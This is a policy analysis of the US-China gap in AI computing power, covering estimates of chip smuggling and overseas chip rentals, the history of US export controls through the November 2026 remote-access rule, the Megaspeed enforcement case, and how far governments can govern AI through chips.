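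The United States lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, but China then restricted imports. In December 2025 the United States allowed sales of the much stronger H200, and many people expected large deliveries. Early in 2026 Grunewald forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be licensed H200s, 25% Huawei's Ascends, and the rest smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. Measured by 8-bit speed, the forecast total equals about 730,000 H100s and includes about 440,000 H200s.

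Most of those H200s did not arrive. Nvidia's outlook in May 2026 assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to Mills. Some sales followed, but Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, less than a tenth of the number implied by the forecast. Later that month, Global Times reported that shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, had halted. An analyst told the paper that companies planning to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

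The missing 400,000 chips would have made a real difference, since their combined memory bandwidth would have been half that of all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. IFP estimated that H200s nearly match Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on many inference workloads, and that an H200 training cluster would cost about 50% more than an equally capable Blackwell one.

Even so, China probably acquired more computing power in 2026 than the top of Grunewald's range, about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Grunewald's forecast implied that Huawei's Ascend chips would supply about 180,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's later estimate is nearly five times that. Smuggling also seems to have been much larger than expected. But Epoch AI's Huawei figure is based partly on production plans, so the forecast may turn out to be more accurate than it looks.

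### Estimating a hidden trade

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. On the export side, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations might be false or overstated, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by how much each one sells, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

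The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considers it plausible that anywhere from 10% to 80% is detected. Two cases also make up about 90% of the publicly alleged total, so a mistake about either would significantly change the estimate.

In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The reported buyer was a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald notes that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This makes it hard to believe the servers stayed in Thailand.

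The other case, involving the Singaporean company Megaspeed, is less clear. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company, about 50,000 were missing. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but it has not published a count. Two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the chips reached China.

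Other evidence suggests that smuggling continued on a large scale in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including networking and cooling, that would be about 750,000 chips. Epoch AI counted 466,000 up to the end of 2025, including 280,000 in that year alone. Another year at the same pace would bring the total to 746,000.

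Nanos and colleagues also found traces of the trade in customs records. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Many could be ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests AI hardware.

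They put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the prices in the Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents, $11 billion would buy about 620,000, the figure in the table. This assumes that all the money went on AI chips. The trade seems to have grown quickly. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025 together, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

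Some smugglers work outside Southeast Asia. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) followed shipments through the region and also used Chinese government records to trace restricted chips to universities. Buyers can also be well hidden. According to Grunewald, financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, but Moonshot disputes the documents.

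### Renting abroad

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia's best chips without bringing them into China. Megaspeed, for example, installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and others. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

Chinese developers can also train models on chips abroad. In 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, intending to build models in data centres there and take them back to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025).

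A few customers may do most of the renting. SemiAnalysis reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle, and expected their largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. Measured by 8-bit speed, that would equal about 570,000 H100s, more than half of IFP's total for rented chips.

IFP expected the computing power Chinese developers rent to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, faster than their total computing power. That now looks unlikely. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was studying these rentals in August, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to them. A US rule restricted them in November. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that some data-centre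 operators that took on Chinese tenants now want to get rid of their Nvidia hardware, and that banks have paused lending to such projects.

### The gap in months

Analysts usually measure the gap between models by how long a Chinese model takes to match the performance of an earlier American one. IFP puts this at about 6.5 months, and Freedom Frequency at six to nine. Brookings says only "several months or more", but finds a clear American lead in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks carried out by agents. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

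Test scores can make the gap look even smaller. Stanford University's annual AI report found Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's in early 2026. But a small average difference can hide a large one on hard tasks. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI, says Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost. American models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks.

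### Why the models are closer than the chips

A lag in months and a ratio of computing power are different units, so it helps to convert one into the other. If one country has G times as much computing power as another, and both multiply theirs by g each year, the second country reaches the first's current level after

t = ln G / ln g years.

World computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. With a seven-fold gap, t is about two years, roughly three times the observed lag.

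But a developer who trains a model later also needs less computing power, because methods have improved. Suppose the amount needed for a given result falls to a third each year and both countries learn the new methods. Effective computing power then grows by a factor of 2.6 × 3 = 7.8 a year, and the lag falls to about 11 months. Shared knowledge could therefore explain much of the difference without any special Chinese advantage. Much of that knowledge is public, including the 2017 paper by Google researchers that introduced the design behind today's language models.

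Chinese developers have also found their own ways to use less computing power. In the standard design, a mechanism called attention compares each token of a text with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. A text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons. A model that compared each token with only the 2,000 most relevant earlier ones would make about 200 million, plus the work of choosing those tokens. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had cut the complexity of these calculations roughly tenfold because they had less computing power to work with. Once they publish such a method, though, American companies can use it too, and they have far more chips.

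Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is the most disputed explanation for the narrow gap. It saves computing power because the first model's developer has already done much of the trial and error. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies had used bulk subscriptions to American models to extract capabilities "worth billions" since 2024. They also said this had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. China called the accusations groundless. IFP considers distillation a key reason the gap is narrow.

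Distillation could explain one part of the pattern, the lag of a few months. A developer cannot copy a model until it can use it, so a company that relied heavily on distillation would stay behind however many chips it had. But developers who mostly follow published research would show a similar lag, so we cannot tell from the lag alone how much distillation and published research each contributed.

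Future events may not settle the question either, because American companies are trying to block distillation just as the US government restricts renting. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the combination as a sudden threat to China's developers. CNBC, cited by Tao, reported that the two measures could widen the gap between models through 2027. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

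Comparing whole countries makes the gap look larger than it is for any one model, because a developer needs only enough chips for its own training run. Grunewald calculated that 320,000 B300-equivalents, far fewer than China has in total, could train about six models on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 at the same time. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise argues that export controls can weaken a whole industry more easily than they can stop a single training run. If a leading Chinese developer concentrated enough computing power on its main model to have a quarter as much as its American rival, rather than a seventh, the lag under the earlier formula would fall from 11 months to eight.

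Access to foreign chips, shared methods and concentration can together account for a lag close to the one observed. Distillation may explain the rest, or it may have replaced some research that Chinese developers would otherwise have had to do themselves.

### What the shortage costs

The clearest sign of a shortage is that Chinese companies will pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for some smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI. These chips come without the normal warranty or support. Export controls cause only part of the shortage. Brookings concludes that a lack of capital also limits Chinese developers, especially start-ups. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

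A shortage of chips is likely to limit experiments first. Before a large training run, researchers test many ideas on smaller models, and most of the ideas fail. A developer with fewer chips can test fewer ideas at once, so it has to be more selective or wait for someone else to publish the answer. Following others takes less computing power than exploring, which helps to explain how Chinese developers can stay close behind without taking the lead.

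Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, takes a lot of computing power for a different reason. The model may try the same task dozens of times, and each attempt at a long programming job can run for hours. Nearly all of that work is generating text, so it uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

Serving those customers takes more computing power as a model becomes popular. ByteDance's Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by mid-2026. Chinese chips can do a good part of this work. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted by Tao, said Huawei and Cambricon processors already handle many inference tasks.

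When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model, so the developer gains users without needing chips to serve them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, notes that American chips and cloud services now help Chinese models spread. But much of the revenue goes to whoever runs the data centre.

In the long run, the shortage may matter most for AI agents. A person can read only so many answers in a day, but agents can work around the clock, and a company with enough chips can run thousands of them. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more research, developers with more computing power will be able to run more AI researchers and more experiments. If that is right, a ninefold lead in chips would affect the pace of research much more directly than it does today, and Chinese developers would find it harder to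 stay only months behind.

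## Do export controls hold the gap open or push China to close it?

Export controls do both, but so far they have done more to hold the gap open. The controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many AI chips China can make. The controls on finished chips have helped Huawei win customers, but Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. China's drive for self-sufficiency began well before the controls and would probably continue without them.

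### From the A100 to the H200

| Date | US measure | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, and for tools going to advanced Chinese factories | Chips, machines |
| October 2023 | A broader test of chip speed, and more tools | Chips, machines |
| December 2024 | Licences for HBM sold on its own, more tools, and a blacklisting of about 140 companies | Memory, machines |
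| January 2025 | Foundries must presume that advanced chips from unapproved designers are AI chips | Chips |
| April 2025 | Ban on the H20, reversed in July | Chips |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Chips |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting to Chinese companies, licences for five more countries, and a tighter foundry rule | Chips |

The chip rules rely on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

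TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The 2022 rule covered chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed of its chips, slowed their links and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. In 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed condition and added a test of performance per square millimetre. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but very fast memory.

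The 2022 rule also restricted tools for Chinese factories making logic chips at 16/14 nm or better, or equally advanced memory. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023. The 2024 HBM rule doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a logic chip, which is why smugglers attached HBM to non-functional chips.

US policy on finished chips reversed twice in 2025. The government banned the H20 in April and relented in July, and Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 applications individually, subject to security conditions, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Eligible chips needed a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500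 GB/s, limits that allowed the H200 but not Blackwell. An exporter could send China no more than half the volume it sold in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Routing them through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would buy 80,000 H200s, twice Grunewald's estimate of how many had entered mainland China. Even 80,000 would add less than 1% to the computing power available to Chinese developers.

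### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that normally writes and enforces export controls. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026).

The rule's main target is remote access. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered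 in one of these places. Under US export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it.

"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. This threshold is low for a large developer, but not negligible. DeepSeek says it trained V3, released in late 2024, with 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. That training would take about five months on 760 H100s.

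The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese company could therefore rent a permitted amount in each of many unconnected data centres. That would work for inference but not for a large training run, which needs closely linked chips.

A change of use also requires a licence, so an operator cannot get around the rule by buying chips for a permitted customer and later renting them to a Chinese one. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products a user sees. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Commerce Department's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

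The second part requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Johnson reports that the department judged these countries to carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt, but the exporter has to report the sales.

The third part concerns chips that foreign foundries make for other companies. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it comes from an approved designer. A foundry can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the chip has too few transistors, but the new rule leaves fewer ways to do so, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. Huawei got nearly 3 million Ascend dies from TSMC by buying the wafers through Sophgo, which shows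 why officials worry about unfamiliar customers.

The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) inferred that the Diffusion Rule was partly meant to concentrate the training of large models in the United States and trusted partner countries. The new rule covers fewer countries but restricts renting more.

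Export controls apply to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, and Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, but it has not become law.

Companies have gone further than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite a South Korean report that Nvidia asked the companies that build its servers to stop shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro are reportedly refusing to fill even existing orders from those countries.

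### Enforcement and Megaspeed

Enforcement can be slow, as the case of Megaspeed shows. The Singaporean company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of the company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. On 23 November 2026, it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The listing can only affect purchases made after the 136,000 chips had arrived.

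That same month, Nvidia's Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 1 December that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after 11 hours of questions he accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up there. He had previously been certain that nobody was smuggling them, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. A Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed, which could matter a great deal because a seller's liability often depends on what it knew.

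Enforcement has deeper problems than one delayed case. The American Action Forum, a think tank, notes that officials cannot track large numbers of chips, that allies' controls have been looser than American ones, and that buyers can use subsidiaries and intermediaries to hide their identity. The last problem matters more under the new rule because data centres now have to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

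More restrictions may follow. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the banking committee both demanded stricter enforcement (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tao reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

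### The case for tighter controls

Supporters of controls see computing power as America's only clear advantage in AI. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, but trails badly in AI chips because it cannot buy the best chipmaking machines or use foreign foundries. On this view, lifting the controls would give up the one lead that matters. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, also attributes the growing gap between Chinese and American chips "in significant part" to the controls.

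The HBM shortage is strong evidence that export controls hold the gap open. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory. Those chips would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output instead of less than 4%. Huawei might not have found that much HBM even in a free market, but Chinese buyers stocked up so heavily just before the controls took full effect that Huawei would clearly have bought far more than it can now.

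McGuire also warns against selling finished chips. Selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could make in a year until at least 2028. The chips would also have contained about 420 million GB of HBM, twice China's stockpile of foreign stacks, even though Nvidia would need a licence to ship the same memory separately.

Some supporters of export controls see them as more urgent now because AI may soon do most of the work of building its successors. Rhodium Group describes the view of Anthropic and others that the United States has a limited time to use its lead, and can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows down too. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

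The controls explain only part of the gap. SMIC was already about four years behind TSMC in 2019, when it could still buy nearly all the tools it needed. Even 5 million Ascend chips would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. The controls have probably affected how many AI chips China makes more than how far its manufacturing process trails TSMC's.

### The case for selling to China

Huang has argued for years that the controls help Huawei. In April 2026 he said conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. If Nvidia cannot sell there, that money goes to Huawei and its suppliers, who can spend it on better chips.

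Software may matter even more than revenue. If China's best engineers have to use Ascend chips, they will help Huawei improve CANN, as developers helped Nvidia improve CUDA. They may also publish models that run best on Ascend chips, which would make the chips more attractive outside China.

On this view, selling chips also gives the United States leverage, because a country that relies on American chips, unlike one that makes its own, has to consider the risk of losing them. According to Rhodium Group, Huang and his allies believe that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent.

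Others also worry that export controls push China toward self-reliance. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, concludes that the controls bought time but encouraged China to build a separate technology industry. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, covers a report that reached a similar conclusion. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. He wants Washington to combine targeted restrictions with steady investment at home.

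A practical weakness of the leverage argument is that buyers depend on a supplier only if they trust it to keep supplying them. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Chinese companies lost access to the H20, regained it, gained access to the H200 and lost that too. After those reversals, a Chinese company would want a domestic alternative even if the US allowed sales again.

### China's own barriers to Nvidia

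The Chinese government has also worked to keep Nvidia out of the country's market. In July 2025, just after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Regulators then discouraged companies from buying it, and by November they had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Huawei would therefore have a partly protected market whatever Washington did. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* treats that protected home market, along with China's vast production capacity, as a structural advantage over the United States.

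McGuire considers China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly" a negotiating tactic to get better chips, because China was too short of computing power to refuse chips for any other reason. The tactic may have worked, since Washington offered the H200 within months. But few H200s had entered China by November 2026, and the American licence conditions don't obviously explain why. If Beijing was also holding them back, it must have wanted something besides better chips. It might have accepted a shortage now to give Huawei more business and build up the domestic industry.

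Chinese companies want the chips more than their government does. Some pay smugglers up to twice the manufacturer's price, which they would not do if an Ascend served them equally well.

China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the November rule, saying it interfered with normal trade and disrupted global supply chains. Tao, writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who said a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. Tao also quotes Xiang Ligang, another telecoms specialist, who said the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck and that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time". Both may be right, because Chinese buyers can switch to domestic chips much faster than Chinese factories can learn to make more of them.

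### Self-reliance before and after 2022

China adopted its self-sufficiency policy long before October 2022. It launched its national chip fund, the Big Fund, in 2014, and aimed to make 40% of the chips it used by 2020. Huawei released its first Ascend chip and CANN in 2018. The government's financial support also didn't jump after 2022. The Big Fund's second phase, in 2019, was a little under 50% larger than the first. Its third phase, in 2024, was just under 70% larger than the second but may spend its money more slowly.

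However, American pressure also began before 2022. The United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so the second phase of the Big Fund may partly have been a response to earlier sanctions. The comparison shows that the 2022 rule did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency, but not what China would have done without any American controls.

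The clearest change after 2022 was in what Chinese companies bought. Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, and Chinese factories became more willing to try domestic tools. It is hard to tell how much the controls caused these changes, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule and demand for AI chips then rose everywhere. Huawei would have sold more Ascends after 2022 even without controls, perhaps many more.

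Better access to customers has not yet helped Chinese chipmakers improve their manufacturing faster. SMIC has kept falling further behind TSMC. About 20 months after the controls on HBM, CXMT was making only small quantities of HBM3E, with poor yields. The controls have therefore increased China's effort and the demand for Chinese parts more than the supply of advanced ones.

### Would more Nvidia chips slow Huawei down?

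Selling Nvidia chips to China slows Huawei's production only if Huawei loses sales as a result. It probably would not lose many now. Huawei's chairman Eric Xu says the company cannot come close to meeting Chinese demand, and its output depends mainly on how much HBM it can get. Suppose Huawei can make 1.5 million chips and customers want 4 million. If Nvidia sold China a million H200s, Huawei would still sell all of its own chips, and China would have a million more.

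But more competition would probably lower Huawei's prices. Chinese AI chip makers raised their prices by 20–50% in 2026. If Huawei raised its prices by that much, the increase would account for $2–4 billion of its expected $12 billion in annual AI chip revenue. That is close to what the Big Fund's third phase would provide to the whole industry each year if it spread its $47.5 billion over a decade. Higher memory costs account for much of the price increase, though, so only part of that $2–4 billion, perhaps a small part, would come from Huawei having less competition.

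Lower Ascend prices would also do little harm to CXMT, the memory maker that Huawei depends on, because CXMT earns enough from ordinary DRAM to invest in HBM without Huawei's profits.

Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Software improves with use, and companies build factories for the customers they expect in several years. If China solves its memory problem by 2030, every H200 it bought could displace an Ascend, and Huawei would have fewer developers working on CANN. In the meantime, selling finished chips would mostly add to China's computing power, while selling HBM or lithography machines would let China make more chips of its own. So Huang's reasoning about finished chips is not a reason to relax the controls on memory and lithography machines.

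### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group compared two policies in December 2026. Under strict enforcement, Washington would stop smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraw the H200 licences. Under a transactional policy, it would still stop smuggling and unregulated renting but would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The table shows the ratio of the United States' computing power to that of Chinese companies under each policy.

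| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |
| Transactional | 7× | 5× | 3× |

The choice of policy matters most if Chinese production stays weak. Chinese companies would then have 6% as much computing power as the United States in 2030 under strict enforcement and 20% under the transactional policy. With strong production, the figures would be 20% and 33%. Access to American chips adds 13 or 14 percentage points in either case, roughly the same as the difference between weak and strong Chinese production.

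The two sides disagree about whether strict controls make strong Chinese production more likely. The ratios don't resolve this, but they indicate how large the effect would have to be to cancel the advantage of strict controls in 2030. Suppose, as the most extreme version of Huang's argument would imply, that strict enforcement guaranteed strong production in China and the transactional policy guaranteed weak production. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement would have provided a much larger lead in 2027.

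On these numbers, the case for selling to China has to depend on what happens after 2030. Washington could still cut off Chinese companies that rented American chips, but it could not shut down factories in China. That leverage would be a real advantage if China relaxed its own chipmaking efforts in return for access, but its treatment of the H20 suggests that it would not.

Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably stay somewhere between the two policies because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House. Rhodium expects Beijing to continue building its own supply chain in the meantime.

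## What can governments control through chips while the gap lasts?

Governments outside China can still use chips to limit the number and size of Chinese developers' large AI projects. They cannot keep those developers below the training-compute thresholds in today's laws, because a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips could pass the highest threshold in about 39 days. Location checks and other functions built into American chips don't affect Chinese ones. Any fixed limit on computing power also becomes less effective each year, as developers learn to get the same results with less.

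### Four properties, two supply chains

The usual case for governing AI through hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects. Large amounts of compute are detectable because training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Compute is also excludable, since a government can stop someone from getting chips, and quantifiable, since chips and their speeds can be counted. Its supply chain is concentrated, with only a few companies at the key steps. These properties let governments see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules.

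Concentration is the property a Chinese supply chain changes most directly. China's chain, built around SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, is also concentrated, so there are now two concentrated chains instead of one, and Beijing has authority over the newer one. Washington and its allies can influence the Chinese chain only through what China still has to buy abroad, such as DUV machines, photoresist and HBM, and they lose some of that influence whenever a Chinese supplier replaces a foreign one.

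Governments are less able to cut developers off from advanced chips as production becomes less concentrated. A government with authority over TSMC and its customers could once deny a developer these chips altogether, but now it can only leave a Chinese developer with fewer and weaker ones. That is still a serious handicap while Huawei produces so little computing power. Companies in other countries could also turn to Huawei if the US government refused them chips, but Huawei can't yet meet demand in China. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed decoupling as a risk of compute governance, because controls give those they exclude a reason to build their own supply.

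Outsiders can still estimate how many chips Huawei makes, but less accurately than they can for Nvidia, which publishes its revenue. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Outsiders can use estimates this rough to tell whether China has enough chips for one huge project or for dozens, but not whether a particular company has 50,000 more chips than it admits.

Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry of AI chips. They thought untraced "ghost chips" would be a small problem because building a secret factory near the state of the art would be hard. But SMIC openly makes chips that can train large models, in factories that are behind the state of the art. If China stayed out of the registry, it would not trace any Ascend chips.

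Of the ways chips help governments oversee AI, detection is the least weakened, and weaker chips may even make it easier. Huawei's systems use more electricity per operation than Nvidia's, so a Chinese project of a given size needs a larger building and power supply, which are visible to satellites. But Sastry and colleagues point out that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, and that a determined government could put one underground at extra cost. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of 100,000 Ascends would draw 200 megawatts, less than 1% of China's data-centre capacity, so analysts could find the building without knowing what was in it.

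### Which tools reach Chinese-made chips

| Tool | American-designed chips | Chinese-made chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute thresholds | yes | yes, if the developer or model comes under the law |
| Reporting by cloud providers | wherever the host country requires it | the same, so outside China only if the host country acts |
| Location verification | future exports, if Congress requires it | no |
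| Networking limits or remote shut-off | possible, but not required today | only if Beijing required them |

Compute thresholds have the widest reach because they apply to models regardless of the chips used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A Chinese company that offers a model above this threshold in Europe comes under the rule even if it trained the model in China on Huawei's Ascend chips. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations and put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Alibaba easily exceeds that revenue cutoff, but a start-up might not.

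Regulators mostly rely on developers to report their own training compute. Outsiders can check a published model with a standard approximation for the main training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the European threshold but far below the American ones. Outsiders can get the parameter count from published weights, but they usually can't find out the number of training tokens. This estimate also leaves out later reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of compute and is harder for them to estimate.

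Cloud companies could provide a second check. According to Sastry and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. These companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much computing each customer uses. They may also be able to tell training from inference without reading a customer's data, because a cluster serving users needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. But a regulator's files would show who was training what, which would make them an obvious target for spies.

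The United States tried part of this in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters and called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though the export rule of November 2026 again requires data centres to identify their customers. No American reporting rule would cover a Chinese company using Huawei's Ascend chips in a Chinese cloud. But if Huawei opened a data centre in Malaysia, the Malaysian government could impose the same reporting rules on it as on Amazon.

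### A run of 10^26 operations on Ascend chips

Suppose a Chinese developer links 100,000 Ascend 950DTs. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 8-bit operations a second, and the software keeps them at 30% of that on average. A training run at the American threshold then takes

10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days.

The table repeats the calculation for other clusters and run sizes, with the same 30% utilisation.

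| Cluster | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Ascend 950DTs | 4 days | 39 days | 386 days |
| 320,000 Ascend 950DTs | 1 day | 12 days | 121 days |
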